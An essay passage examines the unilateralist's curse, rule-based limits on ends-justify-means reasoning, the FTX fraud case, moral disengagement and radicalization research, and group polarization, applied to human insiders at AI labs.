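*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the curse to an auction, where the winner may well have overpaid because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives real examples of the curse, including the introduction of rabbits to Australia. It also suggests that a group can decide by an agreed procedure, talk before anyone acts, or adopt a norm of deferring to the other members. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage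 people from acting alone, and describe three ways to apply it.

These remedies also stop some good acts. The table adds a second case, in which a leak would do good, for instance by exposing a concealed danger, but each employee has only a 30% chance of recognizing this.

| People who must agree before anyone acts | Harmful leak goes ahead | Good leak goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
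| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 5% |

*Ten people who judge independently. Each has a 10% chance of approving the harmful leak and a 30% chance of approving the good one.*

With these numbers, requiring one other person's agreement prevents more than half of the harmful leaks and few of the good ones. Requiring a majority to agree prevents nearly all leaks, good and harmful. An organization that let people speak up only when most of their colleagues agreed would seldom hear unpopular concerns.

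*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' own concession that history does not clearly support the principle of conformity. Many people we now admire acted when most of their contemporaries disapproved. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the curse does not affect every agent. People who know they are fallible, and allow for it, will act alone less often.

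One of the ten employees could allow for it like this. She begins with no idea whether the leak is good or harmful, so she puts the chance that it is good at 50%. Her own judgment that it is good raises the chance to 75%. She then learns that nine colleagues with the same information each considered the leak and decided against it, which lowers the chance to 24%. She would learn much less from their silence alone, because they may have been afraid or may never have thought about it. She has to ask them to find out, and asking is much easier for someone considering a report to a regulator than for someone considering a theft.

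### The case for fixed rules

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, only about 31% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. But people who reject consequentialism can still accept the argument from enormous stakes. Many who believe in rights and duties also believe that a big enough disaster can override them, a position known as threshold deontology. They would not kill one innocent person to save five, but might do it to save a city. Extinction would pass almost any threshold, so they too would have to ask whether the act would really prevent it.

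The case for fixed rules is therefore most useful if it can persuade a consequentialist. A fixed rule is one that a person keeps even when an argument for breaking it seems sound. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues for such rules on grounds a consequentialist could accept. He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves, because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If he is right, feeling that one ought to take power for the common good is weak evidence that one ought to. He compares the human mind to corrupted hardware, whose errors look like facts to the person who has them.

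His remedy is a rule against cheating to gain power for the good of the group, even when cheating *would* benefit the group. He avoids the milder wording "even when it *seems* to" because people answer that in their case it really would. He regards such rules as consequentialism applied to how people reason, not as ultimate moral truths. He argues that people who reason that the end justifies the means tend to bring about bad ends, so a consequentialist should not reason that way. Since the rule corrects a human defect, he would not impose it on a hypothetical society of AIs with accurate judgment and no tendency to be corrupted by power.

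We can reach the same conclusion with arithmetic, without any theory about evolution. Suppose that fraud would do more good than harm in one of every 1,000 situations where a person could commit it. Suppose also that he always recognizes that one, but mistakenly sees an exception in 2% of the others. Over 1,000 situations, he will be convinced that fraud is justified about 21 times, and he will be wrong about 20 of those times. He does better by never committing fraud, unless the good done in the one real exception outweighs the harm done by the 20 mistakes. If the stakes are enormous in the real exception, they are probably enormous in some of the mistakes as well, so a believer in enormous stakes can't assume that the exception outweighs them.

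Yudkowsky argues that a person who tries to account for his own bias when calculating whether the fraud is justified may still get the wrong answer, because the same mind makes the correction and may corrupt that too. He also thinks that some kinds of act, including lying, occasionally end in disasters the actor never thought of, which no adjustment for known risks can cover. And he has noticed that when people decide they have outgrown their rules, they always choose more lenient ones.

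Philosophers had worked out similar positions earlier. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no self-interest who could judge every act by its consequences, and he thought the rest of us should mostly follow good general rules. Rule consequentialists go further and use rules to define what is right. Brad Hooker argues in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone internalized them. A rule that allowed fraud for a good enough cause would do badly on this test, because many people overrate their causes and nobody could safely trust a stranger with money.

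To avoid absurd results, Hooker's theory includes a rule that tells people to prevent disasters, even by breaking promises or other rules. This is a problem here because someone who believes that extinction is near can try to use the rule to justify almost anything. A rule consequentialist can answer that a disaster rule also has to work when mistaken people follow it. A rule limited to disasters everyone can see, such as a flood, would have much better results than one that covered any disaster a person had inferred from a long argument.

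Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a related warning in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, published in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed. He wrote that effective altruists try to maximize something they disagree about and cannot define precisely or measure reliably. He warned that people who maximize one thing will give up any amount of everything else, including honesty, for a little more of it. He thought most effective altruists avoided this through moderation and ordinary decency, but that the movement's central ideas supplied neither.

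### When the rule is wrong

Fixed rules sometimes forbid the right action. People who hid Jews lied to the Gestapo, and few of us would want them to have told the truth. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 broke their oaths and the law. A code of conduct that condemned all of these people would be a poor one. A group can also do harm by refusing to reconsider a bad rule, such as never questioning its leader.

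In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear research. They did not warn the passengers, and 18 people died, most of them Norwegian civilians. The saboteurs believed the stakes were enormous, and many people still think they were right to sink the ferry, although Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb. Before the sinking, the saboteurs had doubts about whether it was worth the harm, so they radioed their superiors in London, who told them to go ahead.

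A person can allow for cases like these without judging each one as it arises. "Use no violence unless a government or an invader is already killing people and no court can stop it" is still a fixed rule, and a person can adopt it long before being tempted. It covers the German officers. It doesn't cover a man who throws a firebomb at an executive's house because he thinks AI will kill everyone, though he might claim it does. His country has working courts and elections, and he is relying on a forecast that informed people dispute, whereas the people who hid Jews could see the deportations.

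We also honor the resisters who were right to break the rules and seldom think of the far more numerous assassins and bombers who were just as sure. A rule against sabotage and deceit still leaves an objector many options, including refusing, resigning and reporting to a regulator. However, someone who follows the rule might one day fail to stop a disaster that a lie would have prevented, and Yudkowsky himself stopped short of endorsing rules that hold in absolutely every case. The case for the rule assumes that such situations are much rarer than those in which people wrongly believe they face one.

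### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried is the best-known person to have held these ideas and committed a serious crime. He co-founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where customers deposited money to trade. He was a prominent effective altruist who promoted "earning to give", or making a lot of money to donate it.

Bankman-Fried had unusual views about risk and stated them openly. For most people a second million dollars is worth less than the first, so they avoid betting everything they own. He argued that someone who gives money away should be much less cautious, since the world's problems can absorb billions and each extra dollar does nearly as much good as the last. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying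 everything. After some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would. When Cowen objected that he would end up with nothing, he replied that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

Each round of Cowen's game raises the expected number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but that average comes from a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and a near certainty of having none. A pure expected-value maximizer should still keep playing. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt that expected value is the right guide when a loss is total and permanent.

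FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). At the trial in 2023, co-founder Gary Wang admitted fraud and testified that FTX's code gave Alameda exceptional access to customers' money (Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, *Adam Yedidia — Direct/Cross/Redirect (Part 2)*). Bankman-Fried denied fraud. He acknowledged risk management failures on the stand and said that Alameda's $8 billion balance had surprised him (Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive, *Samuel Bankman-Fried — Direct (Part 2)*).

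The jury did not believe Bankman-Fried and convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who sentenced him to 25 years in prison, said that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury. On June 12, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and called the evidence robust. It found that he had assured customers their money was safe while spending it on real estate, political contributions and investments, and that he had falsified records to hide this. The court also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

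In April 2026 Kaplan rejected a motion for a new trial that Bankman-Fried had prepared himself, Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reported. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the same week as the appeal ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The White House had already said that President Trump would not grant one, Schwartz's *Sam Bankman-Fried is waging a social media campaign for a pardon* (2026) reported in February. In September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* lists two questions in his petition: whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a prosecution of this type, and whether the forfeiture is constitutional. The petition was still pending on October 23, and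 the government's response was due on November 16, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026).

Bankman-Fried maintains that FTX was solvent all along, meaning that it had more assets than debts. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, notes that he uses his own definition of "solvent". Some of FTX's investments, especially a stake in the AI company Anthropic, did gain value after the collapse and helped substantially to repay customers. The appeals court was not persuaded, partly because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person can commit fraud by using a material misstatement to trick someone into a deal. Kaplan had earlier compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying it back. Consequentialists can agree with Kaplan, because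 betting other people's savings can be a bad decision even if the bet turns out well.

People still disagree about whether Bankman-Fried's philosophy had much to do with the crime. The best evidence that it did comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated him. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian (a consequentialist who judges outcomes by well-being). According to her, he said that attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds didn't work, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most utility. Ellison had a reason to help the prosecution, since she had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account of his attitude to risk matches what he told Cowen in public.

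Others see an ordinary fraud. Wise (2026), in *The Altruists on Netflix is unbelievable*, complains that a television drama turned a lucid, premeditated fraudster into half of a tragic romance. Much of what the courts described, such as a shortfall in the accounts, false records to cover it, and expensive property, fits any embezzler. Bankman-Fried also undercut the philosophical explanation. Days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him, in messages she published in Vox, whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, and he agreed that a lot of it was. His answer is hard to interpret because a man who has just lost his reputation may prefer to look cynical.

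The verdict does not settle the dispute, because the jury had to decide whether he meant to deceive people, not what he wanted the money for. His philosophy probably explains the size of his bets better than it explains the lies. Executives with no interest in moral theory have lied to customers when their companies ran short of money, but few of them would have accepted Cowen's game. Thousands of other effective altruists reason about expected value and have not stolen anything. On November 10, 2022, while FTX was collapsing, one of them published an EA Forum post titled "We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable" that linked to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay.

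His views may have had more effect on Ellison than on him. She testified that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal. She said that when she joined Alameda, she would not have believed she would one day send lenders false balance sheets, but that she became more comfortable with it over time.

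## Whether the reasoning causes the act or excuses it

Ellison's testimony fits two explanations. She may have sent lenders false balance sheets because Bankman-Fried's argument against rules like "don't lie" persuaded her. Or she may have sent them out of loyalty, or fear of what would happen to the company, and used the argument to feel better about it. Social scientists disagree about which explanation is usually right when someone breaks a serious rule for a cause.

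If people act because they believe an argument, the belief should come before any plan. They would follow the argument even when it required them to give something up, and they would drop the plan if someone convinced them that the argument fails. If the argument is mostly an excuse, they would start with a grievance, a fear, a loyalty or a wish to matter, and accept whatever argument suited it. If someone refuted that argument, they would only look for another.

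The two explanations overlap, because some people can't bring themselves to act until they have an excuse, and for them the excuse is one of the causes. An excuse that someone invents after acting can't have caused that act, though it may make the next one easier.

### Moral disengagement

People mostly keep to their moral standards because they would think badly of themselves otherwise. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes eight ways people escape this self-condemnation without giving up the standards. The table applies each to the manager in the first section, who hid a dangerous test result from her company's release committee.

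| Mechanism | What the person does | What the manager might tell herself |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Sees the harm as serving a worthy purpose | "I'm keeping a reckless company out of the lead." |
| Euphemistic labeling | Gives the act a harmless name | "I simplified the report." |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares the act with something worse | "Our competitor hardly tests at all." |
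| Displacement of responsibility | Treats the act as an authority's decision | "The chief executive wants this out by Friday." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the blame over a group | "Six other people worked on that report." |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Ignores the harm or plays it down | "Almost nobody will ask the model for that." |
| Dehumanization | Stops seeing the victims as people | "It's a rounding error in the user base." |
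| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims or the circumstances | "If the committee weren't so timid, I could have told them." |

*The mechanisms are Bandura's; the manager's thoughts are invented.*

Some of the evidence comes from experiments. In 1975 Bandura, Underwood and Fromson asked volunteers to punish other people's poor performance with electric shocks, which were fake. The volunteers chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with a group or had heard the other people described as less than human, and the strongest when both were true. Milgram's volunteers were less likely to obey orders to shock a victim when the victim was closer. About 65% obeyed to the end when the victim was in another room, but only 30% did when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

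Bandura also says that people justify violence on utilitarian grounds by judging that nonviolent methods will not work and that the violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. Both judgments appear in the argument from enormous stakes. He adds that people who already prefer a violent option tend to judge the threat as more serious. So a man who hates an AI company may come to think extinction is more likely because he wants to attack the company, and then sincerely cite that probability as his reason.

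Disengagement is usually gradual. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in 126 executions. At first he thought about it when he got home, but eventually it was "just another job". Ellison described a similar change in herself.

The theory describes how people come to feel comfortable with what they do, not whether they are wrong to do it. Bandura's own example of moral courage is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who interrupted the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and told his gunner to fire on American soldiers if they attacked the villagers he was rescuing. Thompson had a moral justification and a very advantageous comparison. We call what he did heroism because the people he was protecting were in front of him and the soldiers really were killing them. An outsider who hears only the justification can't always tell whether it is an excuse.

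Bandura also treats justification as part of the cause, because he thinks people ordinarily do harm only after they have justified it to themselves. Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled studies and found a link between such justifications and willingness to take part in radical action, but they gave no estimate of the link to actually taking part.

### The wish to matter

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski has proposed that violent extremists are mainly looking for significance, the feeling that they matter. When failure, rejection or humiliation takes this feeling away, they look for a way to restore it. They learn from a cause which acts will make them matter, and a network of fellow believers confirms it. The need is ordinary. ISSEP's *Living on the Edge*, an article about a 2025 book on extremism, argues that terrorists and Nobel laureates can share it, and that the outcome depends more on the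 path a person takes than on the need. People also seek significance from one another, which can lead to the contests for status described in the next section.

*Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski, 2016) is the main test of the theory with real offenders. It used a database of 1,496 people who had radicalized in the United States, most of them on the far left, on the far right or as Islamists. About 62% had been violent, and the rest had done things like launder money for a cause or join an illegal protest. The study tested whether the violent offenders had more signs of lost significance, such as unemployment or trouble keeping friends.

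The odds of violence were 4.3 times as high for offenders with the worst record of economic failure as for those with none. In the researchers' simplest model, this means a probability of about 80% instead of 48%. The ratio fell to 2.8 after they allowed for friends, family, age, education, criminal record and other differences. Offenders with trouble in both romantic relationships and friendships also had higher odds of violence, 2.5 times as high in the simplest model and 3.5 times as high in the full one.

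The researchers had no information about romantic troubles for 76% of the offenders or about work history for 68%, so they filled the gaps with statistical estimates. The results held when they assumed instead that anything unrecorded had not happened. But the database relies on court records and news reports, and journalists probably look harder for a troubled past when someone has killed than when someone has cheated on taxes.

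Everyone in the database had already committed to an extremist cause, so Jasko and colleagues could not test whether losing a sense of significance leads people to adopt a cause, or whether it would lead someone without a cause to violence. Kruglanski regards an ideology that justifies violence as essential. On his account, a wish to matter explains why a person needs to do something drastic, and the ideology helps to explain what they do.

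This combination is worrying for people concerned about AI. Few causes offer as much significance as saving the human race, and someone who has just lost a job at an AI lab, or failed to get one, might be strongly drawn to that cause. This could radicalize them, but it could equally lead them to retrain as a safety researcher.

### Do ethicists behave better?

If moral reasoning strongly influenced conduct, professional ethicists should behave differently from everyone else. The philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel spent several years testing whether they do. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel 2013) brings together the results, including observations that ethicists slammed doors at philosophy conferences about as often as anyone else. Some of the figures come from a survey of about 200 people in each of three groups, described in *The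 Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust 2014).

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called regularly eating mammals morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Answered emails that seemed to come from students | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Paid their conference registration fee | 74% | 76% | – |
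| Library books missing or over a year late | 8.5% | 5.7% | – |

*Results from Rust and Schwitzgebel. The last row compares ethics books with other philosophy books, as a share of those off the shelf.*

Ethicists had much stricter opinions about eating meat than professors outside philosophy, but the two groups differed far less in what they ate for dinner. Professors in German-speaking countries later gave similar answers on most issues, although ethicists there did report eating less meat.

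The psychologist Jonathan Haidt cites these studies to support his view that intuition mostly decides what we do and reasoning mostly defends it afterwards. Rust and Schwitzgebel agree that the results fit his view, but they point out a problem with its most extreme version. If people chose their moral opinions only to excuse their habits, ethicists who ate meat would not so often condemn eating it.

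They offer four other explanations and don't choose between them. Ethicists may improve only on the narrow questions they study, may get better at judging what is permissible without doing more than that, or may have started with weaker moral intuitions and used theory to catch up. The fourth explanation is that moral reasoning may improve behavior about as often as it makes it worse. They call the bad cases "toxic rationalization" and mention Robespierre, who may have needed a theory to convince himself that the Committee of Public Safety was for the best.

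This last possibility matters most for radicalization. The average effect could be zero even if an argument led one person to give away half his income and another to steal. The studies also measured minor everyday behavior, and a few hundred professors are far too few to detect a tendency that leads one person in 10,000 to commit a serious crime.

### When the argument came first

Experiments with students give better evidence that arguments can change behavior. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned students to read and discuss an article on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Campus receipts showed that meat fell from 28% to 25% of purchases in the meat group and did not change in the other. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same researchers found that meat's share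 of purchases fell from 30% to 23% among 113 students who had studied the argument, but did not fall among 226 who had not taken the classes.

The students showed no sign of already wanting to give up hamburgers, so the argument was probably not just an excuse. But the changes were small, and skipping a burger is a much less serious act than sabotage. In a similar study of economics students by Jalil and colleagues, meat's share of purchases fell from about 58% to 54% after a talk on climate and health, then returned to roughly the old level within the year.

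A few people have followed arguments much further. In 2003 Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor who had already given away most of his fortune, donated a kidney to a stranger. He reasoned that he had a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying from the operation, so refusing would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times the stranger's. He harmed nobody else. His wife objected, no leader was pressing him, and it is hard to see what selfish habit he was excusing.

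Paul Hill killed the abortion doctor John Britton and his bodyguard in Florida in 1994. Hill had argued in public for more than a year that such killings were justified as the defense of unborn children. He repeated it in his last words before his execution, which Sloman quotes in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*. Nobody appears to have ordered him to act. Ozy Brennan interviewed people around high-demand groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), and most of them also named beliefs as the main cause, as a later section describes.

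Theodore Kaczynski's case is more ambiguous. He had no leader or group. In 1971 he wrote an essay arguing that technological progress would destroy individual freedom, and in 1978 he sent his first bomb. But also in 1971, he wrote in his journal that his motive was personal revenge and that he did not expect to accomplish anything. If we had only the essay, we would think he acted on his theory, whereas we might conclude from the journal alone that the theory had little to do with his motive.

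A long gap between belief and act shows that the person did not invent the belief afterwards, but the belief alone cannot explain the timing. Kaczynski held his views about technology for seven years before he posted a bomb, so something else must have changed, perhaps only his skill at making bombs.

### Whether abstraction matters

People who reason about the fate of humanity usually deal in general claims and may not have worked out how a particular act would help. Psychologists have found that people also overestimate how well they understand zippers and flush toilets until someone asks them to explain step by step how one works. They call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

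In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether showing people that they understand policies less well than they thought would make their political views more moderate. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax and a carbon trading system, and had each explain how two of them would work. After this, average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among those who had also stated their positions beforehand, the average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28, on a scale where 3 is the most extreme.

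In a second experiment, people who explained how a policy worked became more moderate, but people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. Asking people how a policy would work, instead of why they believed in it, therefore seemed to be a simple remedy for extremism. In a third experiment, people who gave explanations also became less willing to donate to political advocacy groups.

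Later studies have not confirmed that asking people to explain policies moderates their positions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice and the third once, with 306 to 405 participants each time. People again realized they understood less than they had thought, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found more extreme positions among those who had explained the policies.

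Doubt may not be much protection against extreme action. Across six studies with 13,055 participants, *Ambivalent attitudes promote support for extreme political actions* (Siev and Petty, 2024) found that people with mixed feelings about an issue were more likely to support extreme action on it, perhaps because inner conflict is uncomfortable and drastic action offers relief. An employee who admits that she doesn't know how her leak would help may still leak. Asking her how it would help can't be relied on to calm her down, but it is worthwhile because the answer may show that the plan is bad.

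Abstraction could also matter by keeping victims out of sight. Milgram's volunteers found it hard to hurt a man they were touching. Copying model files or leaving a line out of a report involves no visible victim, so a person at an AI lab could do great harm without feeling the reluctance that stopped many of those volunteers.

Another possibility is that a theory like utilitarianism attracts people who are already comfortable with harm. In *The Mismeasure of Morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave people dilemmas in which they could kill one person to save several. Those who more often chose to kill scored higher on psychopathic traits, willingness to manipulate others, and the feeling that life is meaningless. These results alone don't show that utilitarians are callous people who use the theory as an excuse.

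Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018) showed in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that this conclusion treats two different attitudes as one. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt some people to benefit more. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, even at serious cost to oneself. A person can agree that brief political oppression is acceptable if it secures everyone's happiness, but not think they must give up a leg to save a stranger. Kravinsky is a clear case of impartial beneficence, and his kidney donation required no instrumental harm.

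In the general public, people's acceptance of instrumental harm was independent of their impartial beneficence. People who accepted instrumental harm had more psychopathic traits and less empathy, while people high in impartial beneficence had more empathy and cared more about future generations. On this evidence, an AI lab that recruits people who care about all of humanity is not selecting for willingness to hurt someone for humanity's sake.

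But in a sample of moral philosophers, the two attitudes were closely correlated. Perhaps studying the theory leads people who began with concern for everyone to accept harm as well, because the same principle supports both. That would be a clear example of abstract reasoning changing what a person is prepared to do. Or people who already held both attitudes may have been more likely to become philosophers, or to call themselves utilitarians. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to measure students' attitudes before and after they encountered the theory.

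### Evidence that could separate the two

Ideally, researchers would follow a large group of people who believe the stakes are enormous, record their beliefs and grievances over time, and see who acts. If one in 10,000 committed a serious crime, a study of 50,000 people would include about five cases. Researchers could get more cases by studying lesser acts, such as leaks and falsified results, but these may have different causes.

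Dated diaries and messages can also help. Investigators could check whether someone's estimate of the danger rose before or after he lost his job, and whether he ever followed his theory when it required something he disliked. His reaction to learning that his plan would backfire may be the most revealing evidence. Someone who believed the argument has a reason to stop, whereas someone who wanted to act anyway will probably find a new argument for the same plan. Changing reasons doesn't prove bad faith, though, as the case of the researcher who refused to help identify protesters shows.

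These tests may show that many people needed both the argument and a grievance to act. An engineer might have feared AI for years without doing anything, then been passed over for promotion and copied the model files a week later. He might never have copied them without the grievance, and he might only have complained to his friends without the argument. It would make little sense to ask what percentage of the theft each caused.

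An AI lab has to protect itself and the public without knowing whether an employee's reasoning will be sincere or an excuse. Good counterarguments may stop an employee who has sincerely reasoned his way to sabotage, but one looking for an excuse can ignore them. Fair treatment may remove a grievance, but a bad argument can persuade contented people too. If copying a model requires a second person's approval, the engineer has to convince or deceive a colleague, whatever his motive. And if the release committee receives test results directly from the people who ran the tests, the manager can't leave any out, whether she wants to help humanity or get her bonus.

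## How isolated groups move to extremes

Requiring a second person's approval protects a model only if that person might say no. If the engineer's colleague has spent a year on the same small team, hearing the same arguments and watching the same skeptics leave, he may be just as convinced. Social scientists have described several ways a group can become more extreme than most of its members were when they joined.

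### Talking with people who agree

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they usually end up leaning further. Psychologists call this group polarization. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 Colorado citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. To check that participants shared their city's politics, the researchers excused people in Boulder who liked Vice President Dick Cheney and people in Colorado Springs who didn't.

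The participants met in ten groups of about six, each drawn from a single city, and discussed three political proposals. Before and after the discussion, they privately rated each proposal from 1 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement).

| Proposal | Boulder, before → after | Colorado Springs, before → after | Gap between cities, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a treaty to cut greenhouse gases | 9.19 → 9.44 | 5.13 → 2.97 | 4.1 → 6.5 |
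| Affirmative action | 5.81 → 6.38 | 2.84 → 1.61 | 3.0 → 4.8 |
| Civil unions for same-sex couples | 9.22 → 9.69 | 2.48 → 2.19 | 6.7 → 7.5 |

*Average ratings from Schkade and colleagues.*

The conservatives began close to neutral on the climate treaty and ended firmly against it. Boulder's averages moved less, but on two of the proposals they were already near the top of the scale. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another. The ratings were anonymous, so people were not just saying what their neighbors wanted to hear.

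That experiment had only ten groups, and none were politically mixed for comparison. Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, ran a larger experiment that included mixed groups. They recruited 724 supporters of Britain's Labour and Conservative parties for 86 video discussions of a government plan to restrict asylum. Some groups had members from one party only, and others had equal numbers from each. Before the discussions, average support for the plan on a scale from 0 to 10 was 7.8 among Conservatives and 2.2 among Labour supporters. After half an hour of talk among strangers, the gap between the parties was more than a point wider in the one-party groups than in the mixed ones. Part of that difference may have come from views in the mixed groups becoming more moderate.

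Groups polarize partly because their members mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favor. Suppose six engineers distrust their company. Each knows three reasons for distrust that the others have not heard, and all six know the same single reason for trust. After they talk, each knows eighteen reasons for distrust and still only one for trust. They have learned something real, but a group of satisfied employees could have produced an equally long list in the other direction. People also become more confident when others agree with them, and many want to be seen as at least as committed as the rest of the group.

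A group can polarize and still be right. The two Colorado cities moved in opposite directions on the same treaty, so they can't both have moved closer to the right answer, but one of them may have. Like-minded groups also don't always polarize. Hobolt and colleagues mention experiments in which they became more moderate when the organizers set rules for balanced and respectful discussion.

Sunstein (2009) argues that polarization is most dangerous in groups cut off from outsiders, because members can discredit whatever outsiders say. He believes terrorist networks often turn ordinary people violent in this way. His Colorado experiment can't show that, since it measured only opinions about lawful policies.

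### Agreement about right and wrong

In *Morally Homogeneous Networks and Radicalism* (2021), Atari, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues studied extremism much more directly. They first used software to detect hate speech and five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) in about 25 million posts on Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. They then calculated how closely each user's moral language matched the average for the cluster of users around them.

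Users whose moral language was one standard deviation closer to their cluster's average posted hate speech at a 30% higher rate. Agreement about loyalty, authority and purity accounted for this, while agreement about care and fairness made no detectable difference.

The researchers found a much larger effect among 11,454 users of Incels, a Reddit forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. An increase of one standard deviation in agreement was associated with nearly four times as much hate speech. This figure may be inflated because people who comment often tend to look closer to the average, as their odd comments cancel out, and also write more hateful comments simply by writing more. The Gab analysis adjusted for how much each person posted, but the article describes no such adjustment for Incels. The software was also imprecise. In a test on Gab posts, human readers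 had marked only about half of the posts it identified as hate speech as hateful.

Hateful people may also seek out groups that share their morals, so Atari and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,431 participants. In the first two, participants chose the moral concern that mattered most to them and then imagined belonging to a Facebook group. The researchers told some participants that the group's members shared this concern and told others that the members did not. Participants who were told that the members shared their concern were more willing to support illegal or violent action for the group, by 0.32 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.24 in the other. In the second experiment, a feeling of oneness with the group statistically accounted for the difference, while a feeling of power did not.

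The third experiment used a real group, Americans. People who learned that most Americans shared their moral views averaged 2.29 on a five-point scale of radical intentions, and those who learned that few did averaged 2.06. Chance could explain that difference. The broader result, that agreement mattered more for moral views than for other interests, only just passed the usual test for statistical significance (*p* = .046). Even the highest average was on the "disagree" side of the scale. The experiments make it plausible that moral agreement slightly raises people's willingness to break rules for a group, but they did not measure whether anyone would do it.

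Members of an isolated group can still encounter opposing views. Weigel and Gitomer (2024) found in *Hate-sharing* that Gab's users often shared opposing material in order to attack it. An AI lab whose employees read their critics every day could still be isolated in this sense if they did so mainly to mock them.

### When the moderates leave

A group can also become more extreme without any of its members changing their minds. Suppose ten people hold views about sabotage that run from 1 (never acceptable) to 10 (clearly a duty), with one person at each number. The three mildest leave in frustration, and two more leave later.

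| Who remains | Average view | Members at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The seven at 4 to 10 | 7 | 3 of 7 |
| The five at 6 to 10 | 8 | 3 of 5 |

At the start, the three most extreme members would lose any vote. After five members leave, those three have a majority, although their beliefs haven't changed. The remaining members also hear fewer objections, so group polarization may move the two who are still undecided.

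When doubters leave a group, the remaining members are more extreme on average. Yudkowsky named this process in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), after a technique physicists use to cool trapped atoms. The doubters are like the fastest atoms, which escape with more than their share of the energy and leave the rest colder on average. The idea is older than the name, and a commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* credits it to the political theorist Russell Hardin. Sunstein (2019), in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, likewise describes how polarization grows stronger when members who dislike a group's direction leave it.

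Yudkowsky advises groups to wait until well after expulsion seems justified before expelling a dissenter. Once the oddest member has gone, someone else becomes the oddest. He also suggests that one articulate, stubborn critic makes milder disagreement look reasonable. But he accepts that some exclusion is necessary, since a technical group that admits everyone may get no work done.

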